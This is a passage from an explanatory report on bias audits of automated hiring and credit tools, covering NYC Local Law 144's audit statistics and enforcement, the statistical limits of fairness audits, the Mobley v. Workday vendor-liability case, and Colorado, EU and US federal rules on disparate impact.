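lowest ratio = (90 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

highest ratio = (190 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.50 = 1.27

The published 0.90 is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage, and also with the group being the most selected of all.

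Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. The method assigns all the applicants who left the question blank to each group in turn, but they are unlikely to all belong to one group and can't belong to every group at once. As a milder alternative, the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If this group makes up 200 of 1,000 known applicants, it gets 20 of the 100 unknown ones. The lower limit is then 90 ÷ 220 and the upper limit 110 ÷ 220.

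| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to this group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 20 belong to this group | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. The audits couldn't rule out these disparities, but that doesn't mean the tools had them. The researchers preferred the extreme assumption because it assumes less about who the unknown applicants are. They also doubted, based on earlier research on how employers collect this data, that people who don't answer resemble those who do.

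The milder range can be too narrow, because it keeps the most selected group's rate at 0.50. Suppose the tool selected 200 of that group's 400 known applicants, and the group's share of the unknown applicants would be 40. If the tool selected all 40, the group's rate would rise to 240 ÷ 440, or 0.545. The first group's ratio could then be as low as 0.75.

An auditor can narrow the range because the employer knows whom its tool selected even when it doesn't know their race. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 unknown applicants. In the worst case for the group, it includes all 55 rejected people and none of the 45 selected ones, which gives a ratio of (90 ÷ 255) ÷ 0.50 = 0.71. The best case is the reverse, (135 ÷ 245) ÷ 0.50 = 1.10. This narrows the range from 0.60–1.27 to 0.71–1.10 without assuming anything about who left the question blank. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report only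 the number of unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also require selection rates for unknown applicants.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

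Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and carried out those with the identical results. The department had found the 32 companies in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Gerchick works. Its review therefore covered only employers that had already published something, and couldn't find any that used a covered tool but had posted nothing.

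Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. One reason may be that the complaints system didn't work. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

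Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants who received no notice will rarely know that the employer used a tool, so they are the least likely to complain even though they have the most reason to.

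The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of either compliance or non-compliance. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools.

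The vendor's post lists more proactive reviews among these promises. Timko and Schmidt, who give more detail, report that the department declined to set up a way to find violations other than through complaints. It also declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely used it.

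The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but employers can still decide that their tools fall outside the law.

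### What the law made visible, and how to improve it

Supporters of the law can point out that almost none of this information was public before. While the city was still drafting its rule, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* stressed that the law makes employers account for how their systems treat actual job seekers. Most of the published audits, despite their faults, do use records of real applicants. Anyone can now see that tools sold by named vendors have produced impact ratios below 0.8. The federal agency that enforces job discrimination law would normally have learned this only by pursuing a complaint. Wright and colleagues add that the law created a market for auditors and a place to experiment with audit methods. They also note that no law makes employers disclose bias among human recruiters, so an applicant who reads an audit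 with poor results can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

The law's weaknesses are visible largely because it required employers to publish reports. Gerchick and colleagues drew on these reports to propose ten changes for future laws.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Audits are scattered across employers' websites | A public website, run by the enforcing agency, with every audit |
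| New audits replace old ones | Employers keep earlier audits online |
| Reports come in many formats and lack basic facts | A standard machine-readable format, with the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data covers |
| Audits cover only race and sex | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy |
| Auditors may see little of the system | Give auditors more access, for instance to run their own tests without seeing the vendor's secrets |
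| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Report selection rates for these applicants and a range for each ratio |
| Pooled data and the median hide an employer's own practice | Explain where the data came from and measure disparities at every cut-off |
| Vendors and auditors choose their own verdicts | Publish guidelines for reaching an overall conclusion |
| Readers can't tell who acts on the results | Name the people responsible and describe what they changed |
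| Employers have little reason to comply | Require registration of an audit before use, set clear penalties and enforce them visibly |

The changes to reporting would take fairly little work, since an auditor who has the data can calculate a range in minutes. But the audits would still describe only the employers that consider themselves covered. Registration wouldn't change this, because an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to its tool wouldn't register it. A future law could define covered tools by what the software does instead of how much weight the employer gives it. Alternatively, it could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of why it does or doesn't need an audit. Either would let the enforcing agency distinguish employers that have no tool from those that have failed to audit one.

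Tougher penalties for bad results could widen the gap in coverage. If a ratio below 0.8 led to a fine, an employer that expected a low ratio would have even more reason to say that its recruiters give the score no more than equal weight. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the figures they publish would encourage disclosure but deprive rejected applicants of useful evidence. A legislature that wants both honest figures and consequences would therefore do better to settle which tools the law covers before setting penalties for bad results.

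## Can a system pass an audit and still discriminate?

A system can pass an audit and still discriminate, even if the auditor makes no mistakes. An audit measures part of a process, on a limited number of people, at one time, with whatever data the auditor could get. New York's published audits had many gaps of this kind, and most would remain under a stricter law.

### Too few people

Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule, whether the auditor looked at 100 people in each group or 1,000. But the two results are not equally strong evidence. A standard 95% interval for the difference between two selection rates is

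(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) ÷ n + b(1 − b) ÷ m]

where a and b are the rates and n and m are the numbers of people in the two groups.

| People in group A | People in group B | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

With 100 people in each group, the data are compatible with both no difference and a gap of 24 percentage points. The second and third audits both cover 2,000 people, but the second is much less precise because its group B is so small. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose group sizes that give an audit the best chance of detecting unfairness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, an auditor needs about 390 people per group.

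A system that should clearly fail an audit can also pass by chance. If the hypothetical employer's true selection rates are 50% and 32%, about one in ten audits with 100 people per group will produce an impact ratio of at least 0.8. With 1,000 people per group, this will almost never happen.

In small samples, a disparity can appear reversed. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using the records of about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia. When the model's true rate of predicted reoffending was 7 percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a higher rate for White people. Random sampling alone should reverse a gap of that size in only about 1% of samples of 1,000, so retraining the model and resampling the data during the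 simulation probably also contributed to the reversals.

One response is to let an audit end without a verdict. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this on models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The simulated auditor allowed a gap of up to 5 points between men and women, checked one person at a time and stopped when the evidence was strong enough to pass or fail the model. When the auditor saw only the models' decisions, no audit passed a model that broke the limit. But for two models whose true positive rates differed by about 8 points between men and women, 80% and 70% of the audits were inconclusive, so a regulator that treated "inconclusive" as a pass would have approved both models most of the time.

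### Changes after the audit

An employer can turn an audit pass into a failure by moving the cut-off score, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that selects 50% of group A selects 40% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.8. If the employer then has fewer vacancies and selects only 10% of group A, it will select about 6.3% of group B, and the ratio will fall to 0.63. New applicants, a retrained model or an edited prompt can also make an old audit out of date.

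Vadlamani and colleagues therefore propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical problem. The auditor states a limit, such as a minimum impact ratio, and keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking it. The estimate must account for noisy data, a changing applicant pool, and outcomes that arrive late or never.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A standard test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a fair model. If an auditor runs it every month on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Re-testing a growing pool of data also raises the risk. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone who keeps testing until a result looks significant will eventually get one, even when there is nothing to find. Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

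The auditor could divide the 5% among the checks, allowing each of 12 monthly tests a 0.42% chance of a false alarm. This makes each test less sensitive, and the auditor has to decide in advance how many to run. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that allows any number of checks. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the model favours group A. Each round reveals the decisions on one applicant from each group, and her money changes as follows:

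new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

A decision counts as 1 if the model selects the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, λ, is a number she chooses before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.3, she multiplies her money by 1.3 if the model selects only the applicant from A and by 0.7 if it selects only the one from B. If the model selects both or neither, her money stays the same.

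If the model selects both groups at the same rate, the auditor's wins and losses cancel on average. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her money after every decision, raise the alarm at $20 and keep the total risk of a false alarm to 5%. With true selection rates of 50% and 32%, a stake of 0.3 would typically reach $20 after about 90 pairs of applicants. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake or which group the model favours, so the method adjusts the stake as results come in and usually needs more pairs.

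Chugg and colleagues tested the method on stored credit, census and insurance data, including cases where the model changed during the audit. The method can also allow for a small gap. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same betting approach to check whether a language model's behaviour has changed. Such methods may take time to reach practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor risk models whose outcomes arrive late, explains why such methods are needed but evaluates a simpler version with fixed thresholds.

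### When every part passes

Suppose an employer uses one tool to find candidates, another to screen their résumés and a third to score their interviews. At each stage, group B's selection rate is 90% of group A's, so each tool passes the four-fifths rule. Over the whole process, the impact ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, which fails. If the tools come from three different vendors, each vendor could publish a favourable audit, and none would have a reason to calculate the combined ratio.

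Few audits look at how parts of a system work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents from searches in late 2024 and found 58 that treat these interactions as a central part of an AI audit. About two-thirds of the 58 only propose or describe an approach instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Twelve percent are about hiring.

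Even studies that claim to audit a whole system may test only the model. Davis and colleagues criticise an audit of skin cancer classifiers for reporting measures of the model's accuracy as if they described the complete system. They also cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered a single product, partly because the auditors lacked access to the company's other tools. The auditors disclosed this limit, but an applicant who went through several tools would learn little about the whole process from the result.

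Audits that span more than one company are rarer still. When an employer builds a screening tool on a vendor's language model, each company can test its own part, but Davis and colleagues found that the two rarely work together to trace a problem between the model and the tool.

### What the auditor can see

Each kind of access leaves different questions open.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
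|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing a name or another cue changes the answer | Whether the test files resemble real applications, and whether the employer uses the same prompt and cut-off |
| Documents and logs | Selection rates for real applicants, the prompt and cut-off in use, and what recruiters changed | Whether the logs are complete, which even tamper-evident logs can't prove |
| Model internals | Whether the model represents race or sex, and whether removing that information changes its decisions | How the employer acts on the results |

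Researchers usually call the first kind of access "black-box" and the last "white-box", but they disagree about what "grey-box" access, which lies between them, includes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, prompts and records of tool calls that a deployer holds when it uses someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for a partial view of the model's workings and puts logs and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box". An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

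More detailed outputs can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In one of the tests by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the model's selection rates for men and women differed by 9.2 percentage points. The auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries to detect the violation from decisions alone, but only 708 with access to the model's raw scores. Raw scores gave no consistent advantage when the auditor compared true positive rates. For two models that met the fairness limit, the audits usually reached the right answer from decisions alone but were often inconclusive with raw scores. The raw-score test compares average scores, and the gap between groups in average scores can differ from the gap in decisions.

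Auditors can sometimes establish a disparity without seeing the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm the tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare allowance claims. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute had only tables of the algorithm's past decisions by group, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Complete totals from real decisions can be more useful for measuring disparate impact than unlimited queries to the model.

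Such totals can also protect people's privacy. In simulations, Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the tables to hide whether any one person was in the data. With more than 5,000 people, the measured disparities were still reliable under strong privacy protection. With 1,000 people, reliable measurements required weaker protection.

Auditors who query the model with individual records may also be misled if the records lack even one important input, because the model's answers may then differ from its real decisions. An organisation can therefore appear cooperative while sharing data that are too poor to reveal a disparity.

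### Who chooses the test

An organisation that chooses the fairness measure used in an audit can pass it without falsifying anything. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one model to select men and women at similar rates. Its selection rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but its true positive rates (the share of qualified people it selected) differed by 32.3 points. The model would pass an audit of selection rates but badly fail one of true positive rates.

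The choice of data matters just as much. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) examined an automated interviewer from the vendor Eightfold. The historical data was too limited to compare results by race, so language models played the candidates, with only the candidates' names to signal race. The test could not measure the effect of dialect or of how candidates describe their experience, both of which may also differ among real candidates. The auditor drew special attention to the synthetic data and warned that the results were more uncertain.

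Marketing can remove that kind of caution. The published version of BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on assessments sold by the vendor Harver, comes with a note saying that the findings ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased". No bias audit can support so broad a claim. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that organisations can also manipulate the benchmarks evaluators rely on.

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns of a serious conflict of interest when the same firm is both auditor and consultant, since it may be checking a system it helped design.

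Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about personal and financial interests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that independence should be a matter of degree, especially when AI systems carry out audits. An auditing agent that runs on the audited company's computers or belongs to the same model family as the system it checks may share that system's blind spots, even if nobody involved has a financial conflict.

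### Attempts at stronger audits

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining how an organisation built and runs a system as well as what the system does, an approach it calls assurance. An outside assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to people affected by the system, collects data and code, and rates each stage of the work on a four-point scale. The final grade can be that the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

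The researchers tried the method on a private firm's tool for labelling business documents and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and found that the firm had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the project was feasible. An employee who used the housing system wanted to know how it affected people but couldn't find out.

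These findings are useful, but the pilots did not test whether the method detects discrimination. The researchers collected no data on either system's performance and describe their evidence as exploratory. They also interviewed six experts, who mostly considered the method usable, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

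Singapore has tried outside testing on a larger scale. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that began in 2025 and paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation required every application to be live or intended for launch, and required testers to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), a testing firm checked a tool for screening job candidates by giving it synthetic profiles that varied by sex and race.

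The pilot found that ready-made test datasets were rarely suitable and that testing only the final output may not be enough. This supports checking the intermediate steps of a hiring process too. But the risks that interested most participants were accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. Some compliance work may have covered discrimination, but bias itself was not one of the top three concerns.

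Standards for auditors are also emerging. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. It is meant to make certifiers more competent and consistent. But a management system certificate covers how a company governs its AI, so an applicant can't tell from it whether a particular hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.64.

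Vendors often refuse deeper access because they fear that outsiders will copy their models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes arrangements that let auditors run their own tests on a model inside a protected environment without copying it. For systems that make decisions about people, such an environment could also keep personal records on the deployer's computers. Auditors have already used remote access to examine Amsterdam's model for checking welfare applications. Secure access removes one reason for refusing an audit, but companies can still refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers of the most advanced models still decide what access outsiders get, and often allow them only to send inputs and read the outputs.

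## Who is answerable in law for a biased system?

When an audit or a lawsuit reveals a disparity, the deployer and the vendor can each blame the other. Suppose the hypothetical employer bought the screening model with the 0.64 impact ratio from a vendor. The employer chose whom to interview, so US discrimination law applies to it no matter who wrote the software. The vendor didn't hire or reject anyone in its own name, so it can argue that it only sold a tool. If courts accept that argument, applicants who think a widely used model is biased will have to sue each employer that uses it separately.

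### The case against Workday

The main test of vendor liability is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts his allegations that one employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that another turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. His résumé lists Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race.

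No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did. The rulings so far decide which claims can go ahead, who may join them and what evidence each side must hand over. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Workday also argues that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026).

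Considering only qualifications does not fully answer a disparate impact claim, because permitted inputs can act as proxies for protected characteristics. The argument about control is more serious, because the vendor's liability depends on how much control its customers handed over to it.

### How a vendor can count as an employer

Federal job discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor isn't obviously either. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company acted as its customers' agent.

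She started from the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held agents liable in their own right when an employer delegates a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring. Rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview is part of hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. He received rejections late at night, which made it plausible that the decisions were automated.

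Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It relied on an earlier case in which the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin answered that the appeals court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and had assumed that employers closely control their supervisors. Neither reason applies to a large vendor whose customers, by Mobley's account, don't closely control its tools.

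At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a hypothetical vendor that, without telling its customers, knowingly sells them a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

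Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, which left only his claim of disparate impact. She also found that he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers. The EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, had argued in a brief that Workday did function as an employment agency, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

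By Lin's reasoning, the more a vendor's software decides, the more exposed the vendor is to liability. If the hypothetical employer wrote the criteria and chose the cut-off, and the software only applied them, the vendor could argue that it had not taken over any of the employer's role. That argument would be much harder to make if the vendor's own model ranked the applicants and automatically rejected low scorers. The employer could be liable in both situations.

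### The June 2026 ruling and the class hearing

In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, sex discrimination claims and claims under California law. Workday objected that California law could not cover people in other states who had applied for jobs outside California. On June 22, 2026 Lin rejected this argument because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to establish a customer's liability first. If other courts agree, a vendor based in California could face claims under California law from applicants anywhere in the country.

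Lin also let a disability claim proceed, in which one plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. She threw out a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. An appeals court could therefore still overturn her reading of that statute.

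The case could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. At that stage, she did not think it mattered that applicants had different qualifications or that the tools might work differently for different employers, because all the applicants had allegedly lost a chance to compete on equal terms.

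The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their other claims as a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It makes these arguments:

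- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 people in the age claim, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
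- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument shows that an individual rejection is weak evidence of bias. BIN 1230 cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants will be rejected whether or not software scores them. But these totals don't show whether employers that used the features selected some groups less often, which a disparate-impact claim must show.

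The argument about configuration is stronger, because the same model can produce a large disparity at one cut-off and none at another. The plaintiffs need to show that the features disadvantage a group across many employers despite differences in configuration.

Plaintiffs may struggle to get the data they need to prove their case. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own these records, so the court found that Workday did not control them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some customers who received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. If vendors become liable for their customers' screening while the customers keep the records, plaintiffs may have to collect evidence from hundreds of companies to prove a case against one vendor.

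### Should the law require prevention or explanation?

Lawsuits assign responsibility after people have been harmed. Legislators can also impose duties in advance, and Colorado has tried two approaches. Its 2024 act would have required vendors and deployers to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which mainly requires vendors and deployers to tell people what happened. The EU's AI Act is closer to Colorado's 2024 act.

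| | Colorado's 2024 act | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | Never took effect | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| Main duty | Take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Look for bias in data, reduce it and provide human oversight | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review |
| Assessment in advance | Impact assessments by deployers | Assessment by vendors before sale | None |

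Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them, but the Act sets no maximum disparity between groups. Under Article 14, vendors must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

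Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the vendor's duties when it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen résumés may therefore become responsible for the checks that a vendor of hiring software would have done. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that are more than a trivial factor in a decision and affect its outcome, for instance by ranking people. This is broader than New York City's test, which excludes a score that counts for no more than some other factor and can't overrule other conclusions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a deployer in Colorado must tell people that it uses such a tool and explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can correct factual errors, though not the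 score, and ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the main evidence rather than simply defer to the tool.

Under SB 26-189, when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court divides liability between the vendor and the deployer by relative fault. Vendors generally aren't liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the vendor had not intended or documented. Neither can use a contract to shift its own liability for discrimination to the other, so a large vendor can't make a small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes.

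#### The arguments for each approach

The main argument for prevention is that a rejected applicant can't see group selection rates and the deployer usually can. A duty to check makes the party with the data look for bias before the system harms anyone. Critics answer that such laws are costly and vague. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 act. A duty to avoid discrimination also doesn't specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness applies.

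Notice and review are cheaper and easier to define. They can help someone whose file has the wrong employment date, and they leave discrimination to laws that courts already know how to apply. EPIC, a privacy and civil rights group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new statute drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, and exempts many likely users of these tools. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute.

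Reviewing single rejections won't reveal a group disparity, so a state that relies on notice needs discrimination lawsuits to deal with disparate impact. The Workday case shows how hard it can be to get the evidence for such a lawsuit. But New York City's experience suggests that duties to test achieve little when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and nobody checks. Preventing group disparities through required testing still seems better than relying on lawsuits, provided that someone enforces the requirement.

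#### The challenge to Colorado's law

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, arguing that parts of it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the court ordered that the delay also cover any replacement passed in the same session. The delay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to block the law. EPIC notes that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions, which may leave xAI with little to challenge.

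### What US agencies still enforce

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, but the law applicants can use themselves has changed much less. The federal shift began in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by Seyfarth Shaw).

In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of that month. It also withdrew guidance on AI and disability discrimination and cut many of the statisticians and economists it would need for disparate-impact cases. On June 4, 2026, it approved a new enforcement plan (EEOC, 2026). According to Colosimo in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, the plan prioritizes intentional discrimination, and its targets include employers' race- or sex-based quotas.

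The EEOC can't abolish disparate-impact liability in employment. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory agenda that it can issue binding rules under that statute only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. SHRM reported in December 2026 that the EEOC had voted to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. That vote takes away a familiar measure of disparate impact, but workers can still sue over it.

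The change goes further in credit, where CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends the main rules against discrimination in lending, effective July 21, 2026. Since 1977, the rules had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. They now state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides no such liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

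| | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal statute | Title VII | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Does the text expressly provide for disparate impact? | Yes, since 1991 | No |
| Agency's policy | EEOC avoids such cases | CFPB says the statute doesn't allow them |
| Can the person affected still sue? | Yes | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

The CFPB says its rule clarifies what the statute requires. The National Consumer Law Center disputes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, arguing that Congress, the courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear which side the courts will take. Mortgage applicants can also turn to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015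 covers disparate impact. State laws can still apply.

### What bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors also examine how banks manage their models. From 2011 they relied on a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice as testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and having independent experts challenge them, and it applies these principles to models from vendors that won't share their code.

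The guidance is not binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can act, however, if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance defines model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences, so a credit model that predicts defaults accurately could meet its standards and still have a large disparity between groups.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. A conventional credit-scoring model is therefore covered, but a language model that summarises the application for a loan officer is not, even though its output may change with the wording of a prompt. Waiting may be reasonable, since methods designed for statistical models may not suit language models. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies, says they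 plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

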